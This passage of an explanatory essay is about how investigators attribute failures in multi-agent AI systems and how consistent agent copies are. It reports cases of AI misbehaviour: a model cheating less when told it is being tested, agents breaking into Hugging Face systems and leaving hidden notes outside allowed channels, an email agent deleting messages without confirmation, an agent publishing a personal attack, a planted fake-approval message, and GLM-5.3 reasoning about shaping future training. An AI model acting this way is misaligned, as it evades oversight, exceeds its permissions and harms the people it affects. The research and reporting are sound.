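Several steps in the payroll trace pass this test. The payroll server would have stayed off the list if the brief had set a 35-day rule, or if A had checked 35 days of activity on its own initiative. B could also have rejected the list for lack of evidence. Under the definition, the brief is to blame because its 48-hour rule came first, but coming first does not make a mistake worse than the ones that followed.

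Researchers assign blame differently in such cases. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) blames an instruction if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out without repairing it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a later checker if catching such errors was explicitly its job, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the problem. The first rule points to the brief and the second probably points to B, so two careful investigators could reach different answers from the same payroll trace without either misreading it.

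Omissions are also hard to trace, because there may be no wrong action to correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses tasks that end with a database in a certain state. If an agent failed without making any faulty change to the database, the paper puts the failure label at the point where the agent gave up.

### From Who&When to longer runs

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People designed some of the systems by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, discussing the cases they were unsure about until they agreed. The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps in three ways:

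- *All at once.* The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step.* The model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges decisive.
- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step.

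A method can be good at finding the agent that caused a failure but poor at finding the step. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same three methods with a newer model, GLM-5.2. When the model read everything at once, it named the right agent in 62.5% of runs, the highest rate of the three methods, but the right step in only 17.9%, the lowest.

Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, along with each agent's full input, the system's settings and a working copy of the system. When they removed the inputs and settings, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent responsible for a failure, and from 30% to 17% at identifying the step. This is good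 evidence for logging the exact wording of each brief.

Zhang and colleagues tested much longer runs. Their benchmark, LongRCA Bench, has 1,140 natural failures from coding, travel planning and other tasks, with an average of 156 steps. In the median run, 48 more steps followed the decisive error. In one case, a travel agent recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but left the lodging total wrong. The researchers' method uses summaries to find suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and of the instructions behind them to check whether an instruction already contained the error.

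For each of the three sets of failures, this table shows the method that found the right step most often:

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs with full traces | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 long runs | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

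On Who&When, a method from Wang and colleagues named the right agent more often, in about 77% of runs, but found the right step less often. The tests used different models and tasks, so the table does not isolate the effect of length. The TraceElephant scores are for an investigator who knows the correct answer to the task, and step accuracy falls to 27.6% without it. On LongRCA Bench, always guessing the role that the experts blamed most often for that kind of task would score 40.3%, which makes 51.1% less impressive. A stronger model, Kimi K3, raised step accuracy to 31.5% on a subset of 200 runs.

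All these runs are small compared with the largest jobs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, and no benchmark tests attribution near that scale.

### Errors planted on purpose

The highest scores come from failures that researchers created themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then injected one error. This produced 12,326 failures whose causes were known without asking experts. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.86% on 6,257 text runs with a small program that compares the wording of the steps.

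These scores do not carry over to natural failures. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same program on TraceElephant, it found the right step in only 27.06% of runs. They also tested a method from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which scored 18.81% on TraceElephant, compared with 63.29% on its original test. That test used data from *AgenTracer*, a project that labels failures by replaying runs and injecting faults.

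*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, a simple classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time found 95–100% of the injected errors. The classifier could not compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have recognised something in the wording. In one of those systems, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the injected error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

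Models trained on ALFAgent's labels learned this shortcut. They scored 99.7–100%, but their accuracy fell by 31–99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. A company choosing an attribution tool should ask how it performs on natural failures, preferably from systems like its own.

### When experts disagree

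Scores on natural failures are low partly because people disagree about which role and step caused the failure. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the comparisons, they chose steps that were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later resolved the disagreements, but a program that always matched one annotator would still often have disagreed with another.

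*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps they flagged, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three. Some disagreements come from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first.

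In and colleagues keep all these answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They then ask a model for its answer several times and rank its choices the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-designed systems and 0.79 on automatically assembled ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies improved the results further. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

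A ranked list helps an engineer, who can fix several weaknesses at once, starting with those everyone noticed. It is less useful in a dispute between two firms over whose agent caused a loss.

Broader questions can get more reliable answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether a failure on a software engineering test was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. Human reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An AI system that could run the code and tests reached 0.833, close to human agreement. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. The payroll company could ask whether the fault lay in the brief or in what an instance did with it, and might get a reliable answer even if it could not identify the exact step.

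### Following an error through a graph

If nobody kept a provenance graph during the run, the method from Deng and colleagues can reconstruct the connections between steps from an ordinary log:

1. A language model works out which entries belong together, such as a request and its result, and which steps use information from earlier ones. These links form a dependency graph.
2. The model flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
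3. It traces each flagged step back to its sources and forward to the steps that used, worsened or corrected its output. This produces a second graph, which shows how the failure spread.
4. The model compares the possible causes. For each one, it considers whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have led to success.

In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left that film out and included the one below it. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The graph links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19. The table was correct, so the error began at step 16.

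Wang and colleagues also build a graph, and they have a rule for assigning blame when an orchestrator and the agent it directs get stuck in a loop. They blame the orchestrator if it keeps giving essentially the same command despite repeated errors, and the other agent if it still fails after the orchestrator suggests sensible changes. They also discount any error that a later step corrected. On Who&When, their method found the right step in 52.0% of runs from automatically assembled systems and 29.3% of runs from hand-designed ones.

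Both methods depend on a model's opinion of what would have happened after a correction. Neither runs the corrected version to find out.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

The payroll company's engineers could test a suspected cause by restoring a test copy of the cloud account to the moment before A checked the activity records. They would have A check 35 days of records instead of two, then let new instances finish the job. If the payroll server survived, they would have evidence that A's short check mattered.

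*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a method called Causal Agent Replay. It keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, changes that step, and reruns the rest repeatedly to get a range of outcomes, because a model can respond differently to the same brief. So far, the method's developer has validated it only on two artificial examples.

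The engineers also need to replay the job with nothing changed. If the instances delete the payroll server in 19 of 20 unchanged replays but in only 1 of 20 with the longer check, the short check clearly had a large effect. If they delete it in only half of the unchanged replays, chance also played a large part, and a single replay with the longer check and no deletion proves very little.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a way to search for a cause without first guessing the right correction. Researchers continue the run from different points and estimate the chance of success from each one. If that chance falls sharply between two points, the step between them is a likely cause.

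Replay has improved attribution only modestly so far, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Their method first reads the trace to choose suspected causes and then reruns the system to check them, so it can miss a cause that did not look suspicious in the trace.

A replay can also differ from the original run in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed sequence of actions, no language model, and tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved the system in 24 states and restored several copies of each. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time.

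The saved states had left out the system's place in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 replays matched the original run. They argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should replay the run and report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original. They found no such report for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

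Short-lived instances are in one respect easier to replay than persistent agents. An instance like A starts with a brief, and a full log contains everything it received after that, whereas a persistent agent may also have relied on memories it has since changed. The company still needs access to the same model version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with a vendor-hosted model, in which case investigators have to compare the results of many runs.

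### Dividing the blame

A perfect replay could still show that several errors were necessary. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a way to measure how responsible each one was. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular action, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Suppose the payroll server case involved three errors: the 48-hour rule in the brief, A's weekend check and B's approval. C is not among them because its brief gave it no decision to make. Correcting any one of the three errors would have saved the server without any other change, so *k* is 0 and each error has a responsibility of 1. Several parties can each be fully responsible because these values are not shares of a total.

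Now suppose the company had three reviewers and needed two of them to approve the list, and all three did. Changing one reviewer's vote would not have stopped the deletion unless one of the others had also voted no, so *k* is 1 and each reviewer has a responsibility of 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

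*Shapley shares*, which come from game theory, divide a fixed total. The calculation adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns the whole loss in each order to the error that completes the failure. An error's share is the average amount assigned to it. The payroll failure needed all three errors, so the last one always completes it. Each error comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is 1/3. With the three reviewers, the second approval completes the failure. Each reviewer is second in two of the six orders, so each share is again 1/3.

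Shapley shares are convenient for dividing a loss because they add up to the whole amount. But a company can change them by adding more instances. If it had required two approvals and received both, there would have been four necessary errors, and the brief's share would have fallen from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the person who wrote it would have done nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern's measure would still give the brief a responsibility of 1. A company that decides how many instances to run should therefore not be able to reduce its share of a loss by counting each one separately.

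Shapley shares also require estimating what would have happened with every combination of errors. Three errors have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, so investigators of a large system would have to work from a sample of the combinations.

Neither calculation accounts for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern do this with a separate *degree of blame*, which averages responsibility over the situations that someone considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. B saw only A's list, which reduces B's blame and makes it relevant who decided what B would see.

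### What blame can change

A has ended, so it cannot learn from a share of the blame. Three things that shaped its work can still change:

- *The brief.* The company can replace the 48-hour rule immediately, and every later instance will receive the new one.
- *The permissions.* The company can let C switch servers off but not delete them.
- *The model's training.* The developer can train a new version if instances keep making the same mistake despite a clear brief.

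Replays can help the company choose a fix. If it changes only the brief and new instances stop listing the payroll server, a better brief may be enough. If they sometimes list it anyway, the company should restrict what they can do and report the problem to the developer, because a customer who rents the model usually cannot fix its training.

Imperfect attribution can still lead to better instructions. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process. A company can also limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis by testing a new brief before adopting it.

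*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), finds that existing multi-agent systems mostly cannot use a diagnosis to reassign roles or change how agents work together. Someone at the payroll company would have to notice that B needed its own evidence and redesign the approval step.

### Training orchestrators and subagents

Developers who train agents to work together face a similar problem, called *credit assignment*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If every agent receives the group's score, training penalises a subagent that did good work whenever another one ruins the result.

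The *difference reward* compares the group's score with what it would have been without one member's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the score, z is everything the group did, and z₋ᵢ is the same work without member i's part. Suppose deleting the payroll server costs $20,000, ignoring any savings from the other servers. Without A's list, C would have had nothing to delete, so A's difference reward is −$20,000. B's is the same, because C needed B's approval. With the three reviewers, removing one approval would leave two, and the deletion would still go ahead. Each reviewer's difference reward is zero, so training would give none of them a reason to be more careful.

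The measures give these results:

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, A and B all had to err | 1 each | 1/3 each | −$20,000 each |
| Three reviewers approved, two were needed | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | $0 each |

Calculating difference rewards directly can take a lot of compute. If an orchestrator uses 100 subagents, the developer may have to rerun each job 100 times, leaving out a different subagent each time.

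Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to direct up to 100 subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, points out that a final answer can be correct even when some subagents worked badly, or wrong even when some worked well. Moonshot therefore trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their results during training as outside information, much like web search results.

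The orchestrator's reward had three parts. The main one rewarded the quality of the final result. The second rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do all the work themselves, one step at a time. The third rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents finished, which discouraged it from starting useless subagents just to collect the second reward. Moonshot gradually reduced the second and third rewards to zero, leaving only the first. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% without them.

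With this kind of training, a subagent's mistake can change how the orchestrator divides work, writes briefs and checks results, but it does not change the subagent. In the payroll system, the training might teach the orchestrator to ask for longer activity records, but a new copy of A would still check only a weekend whenever its brief allowed it.

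## Are short-lived copies more consistent than persistent agents?

Short-lived copies are easier to keep uniform than persistent agents because a company can start every copy from the same weights and instructions, while a persistent agent starts each job with whatever it has stored since the last one. Even so, a new copy of A with the same brief would not necessarily repeat everything A did. It might ask for a month of records or look up what the payroll server was for. Uniform copies can also share a mistake, in which case having more of them check the work makes little difference.

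### Chance, context and version

Two runs of an agent can differ for three reasons:

- *Chance.* A model gives each possible next token a probability, and software usually picks among them at random. Two copies with identical briefs can therefore take different first steps, after which they have different results to work from.
- *Brief and context.* One copy may receive a 48-hour rule and another a 35-day rule, or they may open different files.
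- *Model version.* Developers retrain and replace their models, as OpenAI did partway through its Navier–Stokes run, so two runs may use different weights.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which the effect of context depended on the model version. Two versions of Anthropic's Fable model were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.1's rate only to 53%, but Fable 5.2's to 7%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

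OpenAI found a larger effect of context after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. It then tested how often a model would break into computer infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

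A company that rents a model may not notice when the model changes. *GardenBench* (2026) offers a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so that users can ask a model the same questions every day and see whether its answers change.

### How often copies act alike

To isolate chance, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any differences came from the models. Yagubyan compared each pair of runs in two ways:

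- *Tool sequence similarity* measures whether two runs used the same tools in the same order. It is 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence).
- *Argument consistency* measures whether they gave the tools the same details. It is the number of details that two calls have in common, divided by the number of distinct details in both.

Suppose two copies of A each ask the monitoring tool for activity on all servers and then return a list, but one asks for two days of activity and the other for 35. Their tool sequence similarity is 1. Their first calls share one of three distinct details ("all servers", "two days" and "35 days"), so the argument consistency of that step is 1/3.

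Across all tasks, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear requests. The clarity of the request mattered more than the choice of model. When runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time.

Yagubyan also found that combinations of model and task with the most consistent tool sequences succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Part of that link comes from the scoring, which marked a run wrong if it skipped a required tool. Differences in the details did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may be true when one copy searches for "Alice" and another for "alice", but in the payroll case the difference between two days and 35 determines whether the server is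 deleted. A company has to decide which details matter before it ignores variation in them.

The six models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are several generations old. Current models are more reliable but still vary, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

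Those five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. However, 73% of the wrong answers from all the models involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. They also tested single questions, whereas an agent's early mistake can spoil every later step.

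Agents are much less consistent on harder work. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a circuit after experimenting with its pins. GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks in both of two runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. With more guidance about what the circuit does, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to 7 and Claude's stayed at 6. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had very similar scores in both runs, but only because all their scores were close to zero.

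### Chance errors and shared blind spots

Suppose that two models each complete 95% of tasks correctly. An *erratic model* has a 0.95 probability of success on every run, independently of the other runs. A *blind-spot model* always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%. Running each task once would give both models about the same score.

If twenty copies of the erratic model attempt the same task, the probability that all of them succeed is

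0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Twenty copies of the blind-spot model succeed together on 95% of tasks and fail together on the rest.

Now suppose a company uses another copy as a reviewer. The reviewer redoes the task from the beginning, and the company accepts the result only if the two copies agree. With the erratic model, a wrong result gets through only if both copies make the same mistake, so the probability of accepting a wrong result is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With the blind-spot model, the reviewer fails on exactly the tasks that the worker failed on, so the review catches nothing.

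| | Erratic model | Blind-spot model |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 95% | 95% |
| Twenty runs of one task all succeed | 36% | 95% |
| Twenty runs of one task all fail | Almost 0% | 5% |
| A wrong result passes a copy's review | At most 0.25% | 5% |

The benefit is large in a job with twenty different parts. If each part has an independent 5% chance of being one that the blind-spot model cannot do, either model completes all twenty correctly about 36% of the time without review. With review, the erratic model completes all twenty without an undetected mistake at least 95% of the time, although the company has to redo about one part in ten because the two copies disagree. The blind-spot model stays at 36%, and adding reviewers of the same kind would only make its wrong answers look better supported.

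Catching a shared mistake takes a different kind of check, such as ordinary software, a person, a model from another developer, or evidence that the worker did not have. A bad brief, such as the 48-hour rule, can also give copies a blind spot that does not come from their weights.

### What happens when copies vote

Real models fail partly by chance and partly because of blind spots, which are tasks they always fail. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that completed 81.6% of simulated retail customer-service tasks in a single run, but only 56.1% in all four runs. If its failures had been pure chance and every task equally hard, it would have completed 0.816⁴, or 44%, of the tasks in all four runs. If all its failures had come from blind spots, the figure would have stayed at 81.6%. The actual figure is about a third of the way from 44% to 81.6%.

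Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, provides stronger evidence that copies share faults. Four models each answered 200 questions that require facts from several passages, with ten runs per question. The ten runs took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Mehta then tested what would happen if three copies voted, and if the system answered only when all three agreed:

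| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting among three copies of GPT-5 raised its score by only half a percentage point. If the copies' errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right about 89% of the time. Mehta's explanation is that one wrong action early in a run commits the agent to a wrong path, and other copies tend to take the same path.

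Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and consistent of the four, but 61% of its errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two different sequences, compared with 25% for Llama. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because among the hard questions that models had answered consistently, about 30% of the answers marked wrong were right but worded differently.

Disagreement between copies is still a useful warning. When all three copies agreed, three of the four models were right 87–88% of the time, so a company could send the other questions to a person. Even with these three models, about one in eight unanimous answers was wrong, so this check would miss some errors. Mehta also asked three models to rate their own confidence, but their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, and comparing several runs worked better.

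Better models seem to make fewer chance errors in particular. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on each of a set of faults and asked them to find the root cause. When a stronger model, Sol, replaced a weaker one, Luna, the share of faults solved at least once rose by only 2–7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. If other tasks follow this pattern, a second copy will become less useful as a reviewer as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that every copy makes.

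### One track record for a model version

A, B and C ended before anyone could form an opinion of them, but a track record could cover every copy of their model version. How useful that record would be depends on why the copies fail.

A simple failure rate can describe the erratic model. With a thousand runs, the company could estimate the 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. One more failure would barely help predict the next run, and the company could usually just rerun the task.

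For the blind-spot model, the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. Running twenty copies on each of 50 tasks produces a thousand runs but only as much information as 50, so the margin of error is about 6 points. A failure by one copy is also a warning about all the others. If a copy of A ignores a server's name, the company should stop every copy that does the same job until it knows why, much as airlines ground every aircraft of a type when one is found to have a design flaw. The record therefore has to list failures by kind of task.

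Evaluations with few runs per task can also rank models in the wrong order. Mehta estimates that single-run comparisons misrank models 29.3% of the time. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the same agent with the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes.

A record kept only by model version would also credit or blame the model for its users' choices. The payroll deletion would count against a model that had followed its brief, and averaging safe and unsafe settings would hide the hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured. A useful record would list the instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the version. A market that priced agents by reputation would then have to trade precision against the amount of evidence, because a record that describes one setting more precisely covers fewer runs.

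The Fable experiment raises a further problem, because if a version cheats less when told it is in a test, a record compiled from announced tests will be better than its behaviour at work. Records from real use would avoid this only if someone checked the work thoroughly enough to notice the cheating. A new version would also need a new record, since someone relying on Fable 5.1's results would have wrongly expected a line about testing to make hardly any difference to Fable 5.2.

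### What memory adds

A short-lived copy can't learn from the payroll failure, but a persistent agent could store a note that the payroll server is idle at weekends and read it before the next clean-up.

Memory can improve results. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, a 2024 study, agents saved routines that had worked on earlier tasks and reused them on later ones. They completed 35.5% of tasks on a set of simulated websites, while a similar system without the saved routines completed 23.5%. But memory can also preserve mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, a 2025 study, found that agents closely imitate stored runs that resemble the current task, so an error in one of those runs can spread to new work. Both studies used older models and focused on success rather than on whether an agent behaved the same way twice.

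Memory adds a fourth reason for runs to differ. If a persistent agent gives different answers to the same question in March and June, it may have learned something useful, stored something false, or made a different choice by chance. An investigator needs copies of its memory from both dates to find out. If a company runs a hundred such agents, each with its own memory, their answers will also diverge. A shared memory would keep their answers more alike, but one false entry could then mislead all of them.

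False entries can also be deliberate. Willison summarises a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. One of its tricks was to leave a fake message telling the next AI agent that the change already had approval. A persistent agent that saved such a message as fact could act on it long after the instance that wrote it had ended.

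### Lost instructions and drift

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent that was managing an email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives personal agents persistent memory and broad permissions. Yue had told it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for confirmation before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the agent's context filled up, and the software replaced the earlier text with a summary. By Yue's account, the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails and did not stop when Yue messaged it from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

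This kind of summary carries the same risk as a handoff. If the company behind an email assistant had divided the inbox among many short-lived instances, each might have had room for its whole brief, but the orchestrator would have had to repeat the instruction in every brief. A limit on permissions is more dependable in either design, because an email service that blocks deletions until the owner confirms them does not rely on the agent to remember the instruction.

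Persistent agents also have more chances to react to events. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* recounts how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack on its blog. An instance that ended after submitting the code would not have seen the rejection. The agent's continuing public presence also did not make anyone answerable. The person who ran it contacted Shambaugh only anonymously and said the agent had acted with little oversight.

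An agent can drift during a single long run, even if it has no memory of earlier jobs. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were working on security puzzles, and OpenAI found that the agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning did most of the harm. Some kept working for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorization. Ending each instance when its task ends therefore limits drift only if the task is short, or if something stops the instance when it can't finish.

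### Notes between separate agents

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation during training and evaluation. But in May 2026, some of them began leaving notes for other agents to read in an internal service that supplied software packages. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had found a missing file. OpenAI believes the habit came from training models to work in teams and then spread to settings where the company had not allowed communication. Often an agent first saved a note as a memory aid, and others found it and realised they could use the same place to collaborate.

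The notes outlasted the agents that wrote them, so later agents could continue the work. In early July, staff rebuilt the service for security reasons, which also erased the notes, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the puzzles they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), reporting on an August talk by OpenAI executives, described a model that had started several copies of itself to work together. OpenAI's fuller account, three weeks later, instead describes agents with different tasks in separate evaluations. The difference matters for tracing a failure because no orchestrator's log would connect these separate agents.

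Agents that used the notes divided up the work, shared what they found and took on each other's goals. But some copies wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and took no part. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few tried to stop a transfer of private data. Each agent had its own task and history, and more than one model was involved, so chance is only one possible reason for the differences. A track record that described the model simply as willing or unwilling to join in would have been wrong about many of its copies.

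A second group of OpenAI's agents, doing research tasks, exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks. Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit, so agents left their findings for others to use. When a moderator started deleting the pages, agents made backup copies.

Notes like these undermine the calculation for the erratic model, because copies that would otherwise make separate mistakes can all read the same false note, and a reviewer that has read it is no longer independent of the worker. A trace also has to include whatever an instance read from shared storage. If A had listed the payroll server because of a note from an unrelated job, the payroll company's eight log entries would have included A's check but not the reason for it.

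This problem may extend beyond AI laboratories. Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, points out that personal agents could pass instructions to each other through email and shared documents. If those instructions change what the next agent does, and that agent passes them on, they could spread like a computer worm. Giving each agent its own sealed computer would not prevent this if they can all read the same messages.

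### Reasoning about future models

An instance might also try to influence later ones through training, without leaving a note. Højmark and Newman reported signs of this in GLM-5.3, which they were testing at Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). The model occasionally reasoned about how its present actions could shape future models, even though the tests did not mention training and the researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning. For example, it sometimes considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more likely later.

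In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, to keep training from changing those goals, and then pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to reason about how to earn rewards. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that some models describe later versions as future versions of themselves.

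This is weaker evidence of a connection between instances than the notes are. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and a customer's copy of A would normally have no influence on later weights. But if instances do act for the sake of later models, that would support the argument for thick identity in the same way as the shutdown tests do. It would also be a problem for anyone who relies on message logs, since the instances would be working towards a common goal without communicating.

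## Can reputation discipline agents that are cheap to replace?

Reputation helps people choose whom to hire, and it deters bad conduct by threatening future income. A record can still guide hiring after the agents that earned it have ended, so the payroll company could check a model version's track record before running another copy of A. Deterrence requires someone who still wants work after the offence, but A ended as soon as it returned its list.

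A firm that rents out agents can lose income if its reputation suffers, and so can a persistent agent with its own account. But either could escape a bad reputation by *whitewashing*, which means dropping its identity and returning under a new one. Either could also inflate its reputation through a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. Both are easier for software than for people, because a program can create and run new identities automatically.

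### What newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied whitewashing on early internet marketplaces and forums. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

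If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous round, and everyone cooperates. This works as long as each player has at least an even chance of another round (α ≤ 1/2). But a defector who can take a new name can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment. The group could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, which would trigger the threat.

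A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects often enough to make starting again unattractive. When α is 0.1, that is about 58% of the time. After that first round, others cooperate with the newcomer. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to pay the dues again, so it is better to keep the old name and behave. The average score per round is

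1 − α/(2 − α)

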